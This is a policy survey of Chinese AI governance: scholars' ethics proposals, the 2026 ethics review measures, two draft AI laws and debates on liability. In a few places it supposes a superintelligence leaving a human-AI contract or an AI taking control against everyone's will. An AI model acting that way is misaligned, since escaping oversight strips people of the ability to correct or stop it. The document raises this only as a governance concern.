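Alienation is hard to measure, though. A food delivery rider may resent an app that sets impossible deadlines, but might have resented a human dispatcher just as much. Chinese regulators have addressed the part of the problem they can check. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes audits of the algorithms behind ride-hailing and food delivery, which must now let a human override them. Tong offers individuals a rule of thumb with the same purpose, that AI should be an assistant, or at most an agent, but never a master.

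### Wang Guoyu on ethics inside research

Wang Guoyu's main work on this subject, *Ethics and governance of general models* (Teng, Wang and Wang, 2022), appeared about two months before ChatGPT came out. It discusses general models, which can do many different tasks. Wang Guoyu was the corresponding author. The other two worked at the governance research centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped fund the research.

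Teng and colleagues look for ethical problems in a model's algorithms, data and computing power, including untrue or unreliable answers, bias, toxic language, loss of privacy and damage to the environment. Most of these problems begin well before release. A committee that first sees a model when it is finished can reject it or ask for a filter, but by then it is hard to change the training data. Teng and colleagues therefore want ethical rules that cover the whole process, build values into the technology and stay open to change.

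They also have a philosophical reason for starting early. People increasingly learn about the world through a model, so the relation between person and world becomes one between person, model and world. The model partly mirrors its data. If the data leave out rural patients, for example, a doctor who relies on the model may never notice that they are missing. Correcting individual answers would not solve this problem.

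It is hard to decide which values to build in because, as Zhao objects, people's values conflict. This problem is less serious for a hospital tool than for a superintelligence, since nearly everyone agrees that a diagnostic tool should work for rural patients. But a general chatbot also has to answer questions about religion and politics, where people disagree, so someone must choose which values its answers reflect.

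Wang directs Fudan's Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, a permanent center for this kind of work. The institute also supports work quite unlike Wang's, including two reports on superintelligence led by Yang Qingfeng, a research fellow there.

### The two Fudan reports on superintelligence

The first, *ASI: The Minority Report*, on artificial superintelligence (ASI), came out at the Shanghai Forum in April 2025. It discussed technical and philosophical responses at length but only sketched an ethical one. The second sets out the ethical response, and the institute and Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) released it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026) lists 12 writers. Wang is not among them, and Duan and Liu only advised, so the claims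 are not theirs, though the people involved are closely connected. Yang, Duan, Liu and another adviser, Yan Hongxiu, together wrote *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure*, according to the Berggruen Institute.

In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject the common assumptions that AI develops continuously, that people can sort it into levels, and that it is a tool. Yang had already made the first objection in the 2025 paper, which compared the development of AI to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. They argue against levels by citing the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk but depends on technical standards that were not ready on time. That delay does not show that sorting AI into levels is the wrong idea.

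They propose "spherical risk" instead, a term based on the work of the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes human life as taking place inside shared spheres. In this view, people and AI form a common structure, and the danger is tension within it rather than harm from outside. The idea partly resembles Duan's deep-seated risks. It fits AI companions and workplace algorithms, but it poorly describes an AI that takes control against everyone's will, and regulators cannot use it to tell larger risks from smaller ones.

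The practical proposal is an "intelligent contract" between humans and machines. Yang and colleagues contrast it with the alliances that states form out of fear, which a state can leave once it is strong enough. Their contract would be a positive one and would work roughly as follows:

1. People and AI systems work under terms that can change over time.
2. Software watches for "ethical frictions" between the two sides.
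3. When the terms conflict, the system suspends the matter. It uses a four-valued logic, which typically adds "both" and "neither" to true and false, so that a contradiction does not force an answer.
4. Humans then deliberate, and a committee with members from several interest groups keeps the final decision with people.

An "Ethicist AI" would run the contract. It would have one part to detect values, another to arbitrate conflicts and a loop to correct itself. The plan starts with regional pilots and ends with worldwide use.

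Some of this is useful now, since an AI agent that stops and asks when its instructions conflict is safer than one that guesses. But Yang and colleagues' objection to alliances also applies to their own contract, because a superintelligence would be the party strong enough to leave. Calling the contract positive does not give the superintelligence a reason to stay. The Ethicist AI would also have to be honest and understand human values, which is most of what the contract was meant to secure.

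A companion volume, closer to everyday policy, builds on a slogan about reassuring the public and empowering humanity from Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese internet company. CGAIG explains that people will be reassured only if they can understand a system, intervene in it and trace what it did. China's ethics review rules contain versions of all three requirements.

### How ethics review works

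China set out general principles for the ethics of science and technology in 2022 and trial rules for ethics review in 2023. In August 2025 ministries published draft measures specifically for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued the final measures on 3 April 2026, with immediate effect. They cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to such things as health, human dignity, public order and the environment.

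The person in charge of a project applies to a committee in their organisation, with details of the algorithms, the data, the expected users and the risks. At least five members must attend, including experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. It normally reviews the project again at least once a year, and can suspend it. An organisation without a suitable committee can hire an outside service centre. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members are enough.

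Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts whom the government organises:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk

The second of these is partly about political control. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft, and CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) describes one of the draft's purposes as protecting the social order led by the Communist Party.

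The final text differs from the draft in several ways:

| Subject | August 2025 draft | April 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Review criteria | Five headings, with human well-being in the last | Six headings, with human well-being first and privacy added |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected application |
| Records | Must make it possible to identify who was responsible | Must make every stage traceable |
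| Service centres | May review projects for others | May not do both the first and second review of a project |
| Public education | Campaigns and education | Adds raising public literacy in ethics |

The change to the risk assessment matters most. Use by fraudsters and stalkers is not part of a product's expected application, so a developer can now give a complete answer without mentioning it. The loss of the wording on responsibility is also a pity. In October 2025 the Shanghai paper *Xinmin Evening News* had singled out that clause in a commentary on how the draft embedded ethics throughout an AI system's life.

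### The scholars' ideas in the rules

The measures look much like Wang's approach, since they require ethics throughout a project and records at every stage. But this is weak evidence of influence, because the science ministry's 2021 norms had already called for ethics across the whole life cycle of AI a year before Wang's paper. Wang could more plausibly have influenced the measures as a member of the national ethics committee, though there is no way to trace this.

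Four of Duan's five measures have some counterpart in the final text. The second review serves as a threshold, the two-member procedure is a form of proportionality, and public literacy is included. Open governance is only weakly present, since the text encourages public participation in an article about education and the kinds of committee member it names are all experts. The fifth measure, a boundary that research may never cross, is missing, because even the three listed kinds of project can go ahead after a second review. On the concerns raised by Cheng and Sun, the text requires committees to check for "algorithmic exploitation" and for users' ability to intervene, but none of its headings covers whether a system will leave people without useful work.

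A committee could hardly answer that question anyway, because it reviews one project at a time. Fifty companies might each propose a harmless companion, and fifty committees might rightly approve them, yet the combined effect on how young adults form relationships could be bad. Duan calls this sort of risk deep-seated. Finding it would take surveys and long studies of users. Wang Shuo of Tsinghua University, in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, argues that the field's traditional work on norms does little to guide governance, and calls for this kind of evidence.

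The measures also have more ordinary gaps. Review starts when the person in charge applies, so a developer who sees no ethical risk may never apply. Committee members usually work for the organisation that wants the project, and a service centre needs customers. The measures call for committees to be independent, but a junior ethicist who blocks a company's main product would need more protection than that provision gives.

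The procedure is a poor fit for general models. A drug trial has a defined treatment and group of patients, but people find new uses for a model after its release, and a year is a long time between reviews. Developers of generative AI may also skip the second review if they already register with regulators under rules that include ethical requirements. An AI agent that writes software or does AI research might not need a second review at all, since the item on autonomous systems covers only settings where safety or health is at risk. The project most likely to lead to superintelligence could therefore go ahead with only the approval of its own company's committee.

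## Two unofficial drafts of a Chinese AI law and the dispute over liability

The law scholars who drafted national AI laws wanted regulators, not only companies' own ethics committees, to oversee powerful models. Zhou Hui's Model Law would require a government permit before work on the riskiest AI begins. The Scholars' Draft, by Zhang Linghan and others, would let that work go ahead under close supervision. The two lead drafters also disagree about how soon China needs a general AI law. Criminal lawyers have argued over whether an AI system could be guilty of a crime.

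### The Model Law from 1.0 to 3.0

Zhou's group at CASS published version 1.0 of its model law in August 2023, three months after the State Council announced that it would work on an AI law. The English translation is DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

Its main tool is a "negative list" of AI activities that need a government permit. Providers of anything else would only have to file some information within ten working days of launch (Articles 23 and 44). The permit covers research and development as well as release (Article 24), so the regulator could stop a listed model before anyone trained it.

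The draft leaves the contents of the list to a new National AI Office, which would decide based on how important the AI is to the economy and society and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, or stole and misused it. This wording resembles the data categories in China's 2021 Data Security Law. It suits a database better than an AI agent because it covers what people might do to a system or with it, but not a system that goes wrong by itself.

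The drafters wanted a new office because Chinese agencies tend to compete to regulate the same subject, a problem known as "nine dragons governing water". In Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum of short comments on the draft, Mingli Shi points out that China's privacy law gave one agency the job of coordinating the others, but enforcement stayed fragmented. Shi thinks the new office would need its own powers to investigate and enforce, and that existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs.

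Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, which are large models that other companies can adapt to many uses. The duties apply whether or not the model is on the list. Developers must manage security risks, stop serving customers who seriously break the law, and publish a social responsibility report every year. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. The independent body is one of the better ideas in the draft, but the article doesn't settle who appoints the outsiders or whether they can stop a project.

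Version 2.0 followed in April 2024 and version 3.0 on 29 March 2025. Both revisions kept the permit system, and most of the changes in 3.0 help developers. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, had criticised 1.0 for treating open-source models like any others. According to AI Safety in China, version 3.0 defines open-source AI and lets developers train it on copyrighted online material unless the creator opts out (Article 21). Article 81 shields companies from some copyright claims. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues (30 authors in all), also lists tax incentives and other help for small firms.

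The main safety addition is Article 70, which protects whistleblowers. Developers, providers and users of AI would need internal channels for reporting serious danger or illegal conduct, and central government departments would open their own. Employers who retaliated would face penalties. The article's examples of what can be reported include deliberately distorting the results of a security assessment. Since companies do much of the testing themselves, an employee may be the only person able to tell a regulator that the company hid a bad result.

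Article 49 requires public-sector organisations that research, provide or use AI to set up ethics review. It also encourages outside bodies to review projects for small firms that have no ethics committee. The ethics review measures of April 2026 now cover much of this and also apply to companies.

### Critical AI in the Scholars' Draft

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would have existing departments each regulate AI in their own field, under a national coordination mechanism (Articles 58 and 59), and proposes no new agency. One of the seven drafters works at a think tank under the industry ministry, which would keep its powers in this arrangement.

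The draft replaces the negative list with a category called critical AI (Article 50). This category covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and use. The article gives no figures for that level. Leaving them out is sensible in a statute, because a figure chosen in 2024 would be out of date by now, but it also lets regulators set the level so high that almost no foundation models would be covered.

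Article 77 requires developers of general AI to keep it safe using value alignment (training a system to act on human values) and other techniques, assess it regularly and report the results. Article 94 defines general AI as having broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields, a definition that today's leading chatbots already fit.

### One developer under both drafts

Suppose a Chinese company plans to train a large general model, sell access to it and let other firms build products on it. Assume that such models are on the negative list, and that this one is large enough to count as critical AI.

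| Stage | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Get a permit (Art. 24); the regulator has 45 days to decide, plus a possible 10 (Art. 27) | No permit unless another law requires one (Art. 49) |
| Supervision inside the company | Independent body, mainly outsiders (Art. 43) | Safety unit and a named person in charge (Art. 52) |
| Launch | Security testing (Art. 33); display the permit number (Art. 30) | Risk assessment (Art. 42); registration within 7 working days of official notice (Art. 53) |
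| Operation | People can take over at any time (Art. 50); audit every two years (Art. 46) | Yearly risk assessment (Art. 54); random inspections (Art. 62) |
| Major upgrade | New permit if the risks change (Art. 29) | New risk assessment (Art. 42) |
| Maximum fine | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Art. 61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Art. 82) |

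The Model Law sets much stricter requirements before training. The company would have to be Chinese, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that it had emergency plans and technical means of keeping the system under control (Article 25). Upgrades could be a bigger burden than the first permit, because a company that improved its model every two months might spend most of the year waiting for approval unless the regulator interpreted "changes in AI risks" narrowly.

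The drafting of 1.0 is sometimes careless. Article 63, which punishes unlicensed work, cites a violation of Article 32, but Article 32 only gives the public a right to ask the regulator questions. The drafters presumably meant Article 24.

The Scholars' Draft has a more serious gap, because Article 95 excludes scientific research on AI, as well as free and open-source AI. The company could argue that an experimental model is research until it goes on sale, and if it then gave the model away, it might avoid the critical AI duties entirely. Many leading Chinese models are open-source, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, so the exclusion could cover some of the country's most capable systems.

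In May 2025 Zhang and He Jiaxin argued for a narrower exemption. It would cover only non-profit open-source models, so a company that made money from its model would lose it. They also argued that releasing the weights (a model's learned parameters) was not open enough. Developers would also have to publish risk assessments, guard against misuse and fix vulnerabilities, according to AI Safety in China. Some of this is impractical, since a developer can't patch copies that other people have already downloaded.

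Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft lets a company train on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided that the use differs from the material's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The company must also mark its sources conspicuously, which would be difficult for a model trained on billions of web pages. Authors could not opt out, whereas version 3.0 of the Model Law lets them do so for open-source models.

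If an AI model injures someone, Article 66 of the Model Law requires a company that has neglected its duties to pay unless it can prove it was not at fault. The Scholars' Draft reverses the burden of proof in this way only for critical AI. For other AI, the provider is liable if it failed to meet its obligations (Article 85).

If another firm built the harmful product on our company's model, that firm is liable first. Our company shares liability if it knew or should have known that the firm was breaking the law and did nothing (Article 90). Open-source models are exempt from this rule too.

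### How fast to legislate

In 2024 the two lead drafters seemed to agree about the timing of an AI law. Both contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a forum by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues in a Beihang University journal. The journal's editors noted that most scholars now favored faster legislation, although they still disputed the law's aims and rules. In both 2023 and 2024 the State Council also planned to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature.

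The 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI. Zhang defended the change in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, arguing that such plans are not rigid and that AI requires changes across the whole legal system. Legislators could, for example, address assisted driving when they revise the Road Traffic Safety Law. Zhang recommended, there and in *China Daily* in 2026, starting with narrow rules and passing a comprehensive law later.

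In that essay, Zhang adds that regulators should respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". Like Duan's provisional norms, this approach works much better for companion chatbots than for loss of control.

Zhou argued in a long journal essay in late 2025 that China should pass an AI law soon. He finds the existing rules fragmented, weakly enforced and unclear about who is in charge, and he rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He also thinks China needs a law to influence international rules. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou wants the law to cover AI systems from design to retirement, and to stop companies and public bodies from using AI to expand their power improperly.

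The power he proposed to pause dangerous systems would be added after the law had passed. It would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a specific high-risk technology, under strict conditions meant to prevent abuse. Article 54 of Model Law 1.0 already let regulators order a suspension, but only after they had found serious risks at a particular developer. The new power could presumably stop a whole line of research at every company.

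Knowing when to use it is hard. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, a 2024 paper on the safety of foundation models, Zhou argues that the companies behind the models are crucial to finding and reducing the models' risks. But he also lists problems with relying on these companies, including a shortage of computing power for tests, the difficulty of assessing risk, and the companies' tendency to favour themselves. The State Council would have the same problem as Liu Yongmou's limited technocracy, which depends on company experts for information. This dependence makes the whistleblower article more important.

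Zhang and Zhou both want a comprehensive law eventually, so they mostly disagree about what should happen first. Zhou has the better argument on extreme risks, and Zhang has the better argument on ordinary ones. The legislature could follow both by passing a short law with the suspension power and leaving everything else to narrow rules. Zhou treats the suspension power as an addition to a full statute, but it seems able to work without most of the statute's other provisions.

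In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University led by Chen Kun proposed a short law, though for a different reason. Their AI Basic Law 1.0 is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the older drafts, and would leave the details to later regulations. According to AI Safety in China, it bans uses such as terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. The list covers only things that people do with AI and does not include a system acting against everyone's wishes.

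Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, objects to starting from lists of risks at all. In *中國人工智能立法* (2026), Sun separates what an AI system can do (*neng*) from how well it understands and judges (*zhi*). Sun argues that the danger comes mainly from capable systems with poor understanding and judgment, especially when people use them for serious tasks such as medicine or criminal trials, and that the law should therefore match a system's ability and judgment to its task. This approach is useful for a hospital chatbot but less useful for superintelligence, because an AI with excellent judgment could still have aims that are bad for people.

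Other law professors have focused on what the law should contain. Long Weiqiu of Beihang University argued in 2020 that older technology law had mostly promoted technology for its economic value, and that AI law also had to address the technology's effects on society. The Scholars' Draft only partly follows this advice, with 18 articles on promoting AI and nine on protecting users.

Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in 2018 that if AI began to decide cases instead of only assisting judges, judges could no longer be held responsible for the results. Article 70 of the Scholars' Draft lets courts use an AI system's decision only as a reference. This limit may not be enough, since a judge with 300 cases will be tempted to sign whatever the system suggests.

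In 2020, Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University proposed that people should own the data that comes from them, and that companies that process the data should have a separate right to use it and profit from it. Applied to AI training, this would give people a much stronger claim than Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft, which gives copyright owners neither a veto nor payment.

Official signals about an AI law were mixed in 2026. After the April articles in state media against a general law, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China intended to speed up AI legislation. The country's new five-year plan calls for better AI laws and for rules on the respective responsibilities of developers, operators and users. In September the Supreme People's Court confirmed that China still had no dedicated AI law. Meanwhile, the experts kept working, and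 AI Safety in China covered their draft laws again in its 30th brief, in October.

### Who is liable when AI causes harm

Without an AI law, courts have to apply general law. On 7 September, the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. The default is fault liability, so a victim has to show that someone was at fault unless a statute provides otherwise. This is harder on victims than the Model Law would be, because an outsider can rarely find out what went wrong inside a model.

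The court also extended the notice rule for websites to generative AI. The court's newspaper explained that a provider is liable if its chatbot defames someone and it fails to act promptly once the victim complains. Article 87 of the Scholars' Draft has a similar rule for users who cause harm with AI. People who give away code and openly describe its functions and safety risks may escape liability.

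Chinese judges had already ruled both ways on whether providers are liable for false statements by AI. In the country's first "AI hallucination" case, the provider did not have to pay, but in another case, where an AI made up criminal charges, the provider did. According to a later article in the same newspaper, the court deliberately left open whether training on copyrighted data is fair use and whether AI output can have copyright. The Scholars' Draft answers both questions, mostly in favour of developers and users.

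All these rules place liability on people and companies. Liu Xianquan, a criminal law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, argued in 2018 that this will not always be enough. In his view, a robot that stays within its programming is a tool, and the people behind it are responsible for what it does. But a future AI that acted outside its programming, of its own will, could itself be criminally liable. Courts could then punish it by deleting its data, modifying its program or destroying it.

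Liu Xianquan has found a real gap in criminal law. If an AI did something terrible that nobody intended or could have foreseen, there would be nobody to convict. But the state can shut down a dangerous machine without convicting it. His test has also become harder to apply. Nobody programs a language model's behaviour step by step, so in a sense today's models already act outside their programming. The test now depends on whether the machine has a will of its own, which no court knows how to establish.

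Liu Yanhong, another criminal law professor, attacked this kind of scholarship in a 2019 article on what she called its anti-intellectual turn. She argued that legal scholars were attaching the word AI to old topics and inventing pseudo-problems, including whether AI systems can be legal subjects. In her view, lawyers only need to work out how the basic doctrines of law apply to the new facts AI presents, because AI does not challenge the doctrines themselves.

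The Supreme People's Court has done more or less what Liu Yanhong recommended and decided AI disputes under the Civil Code and other existing laws. Her criticism is also right about victims, who gain nothing when a court punishes a program that has no money. Her criticism is weaker when applied to the future, because AI agents now take long series of actions that no person has checked, and the question of who is responsible for those actions is no longer a pseudo-problem.

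Sun takes a position between the two. He argues that the law normally holds people responsible because they can understand and control what they do, so a powerful machine is not a full subject of liability, and developers, deployers and users should usually pay. But he would consider giving highly autonomous AI a limited legal personality in the future, as a way to assign liability. Companies are a precedent, since the law treats them as persons although they have no minds. But a company has assets, and unless the law also required an AI system to be backed by money or insurance, its developer could use the system's legal personality to avoid paying.

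The Scholars' Draft uses insurance without making AI a legal person. An injured person could claim directly from the insurer, and whoever was liable would pay any shortfall (Article 91). But Article 26 only encourages companies to buy insurance. If an uninsured agent caused harm that nobody could have foreseen, its provider could prove itself not at fault. The victim would then get nothing unless the agent counted as a defective product.
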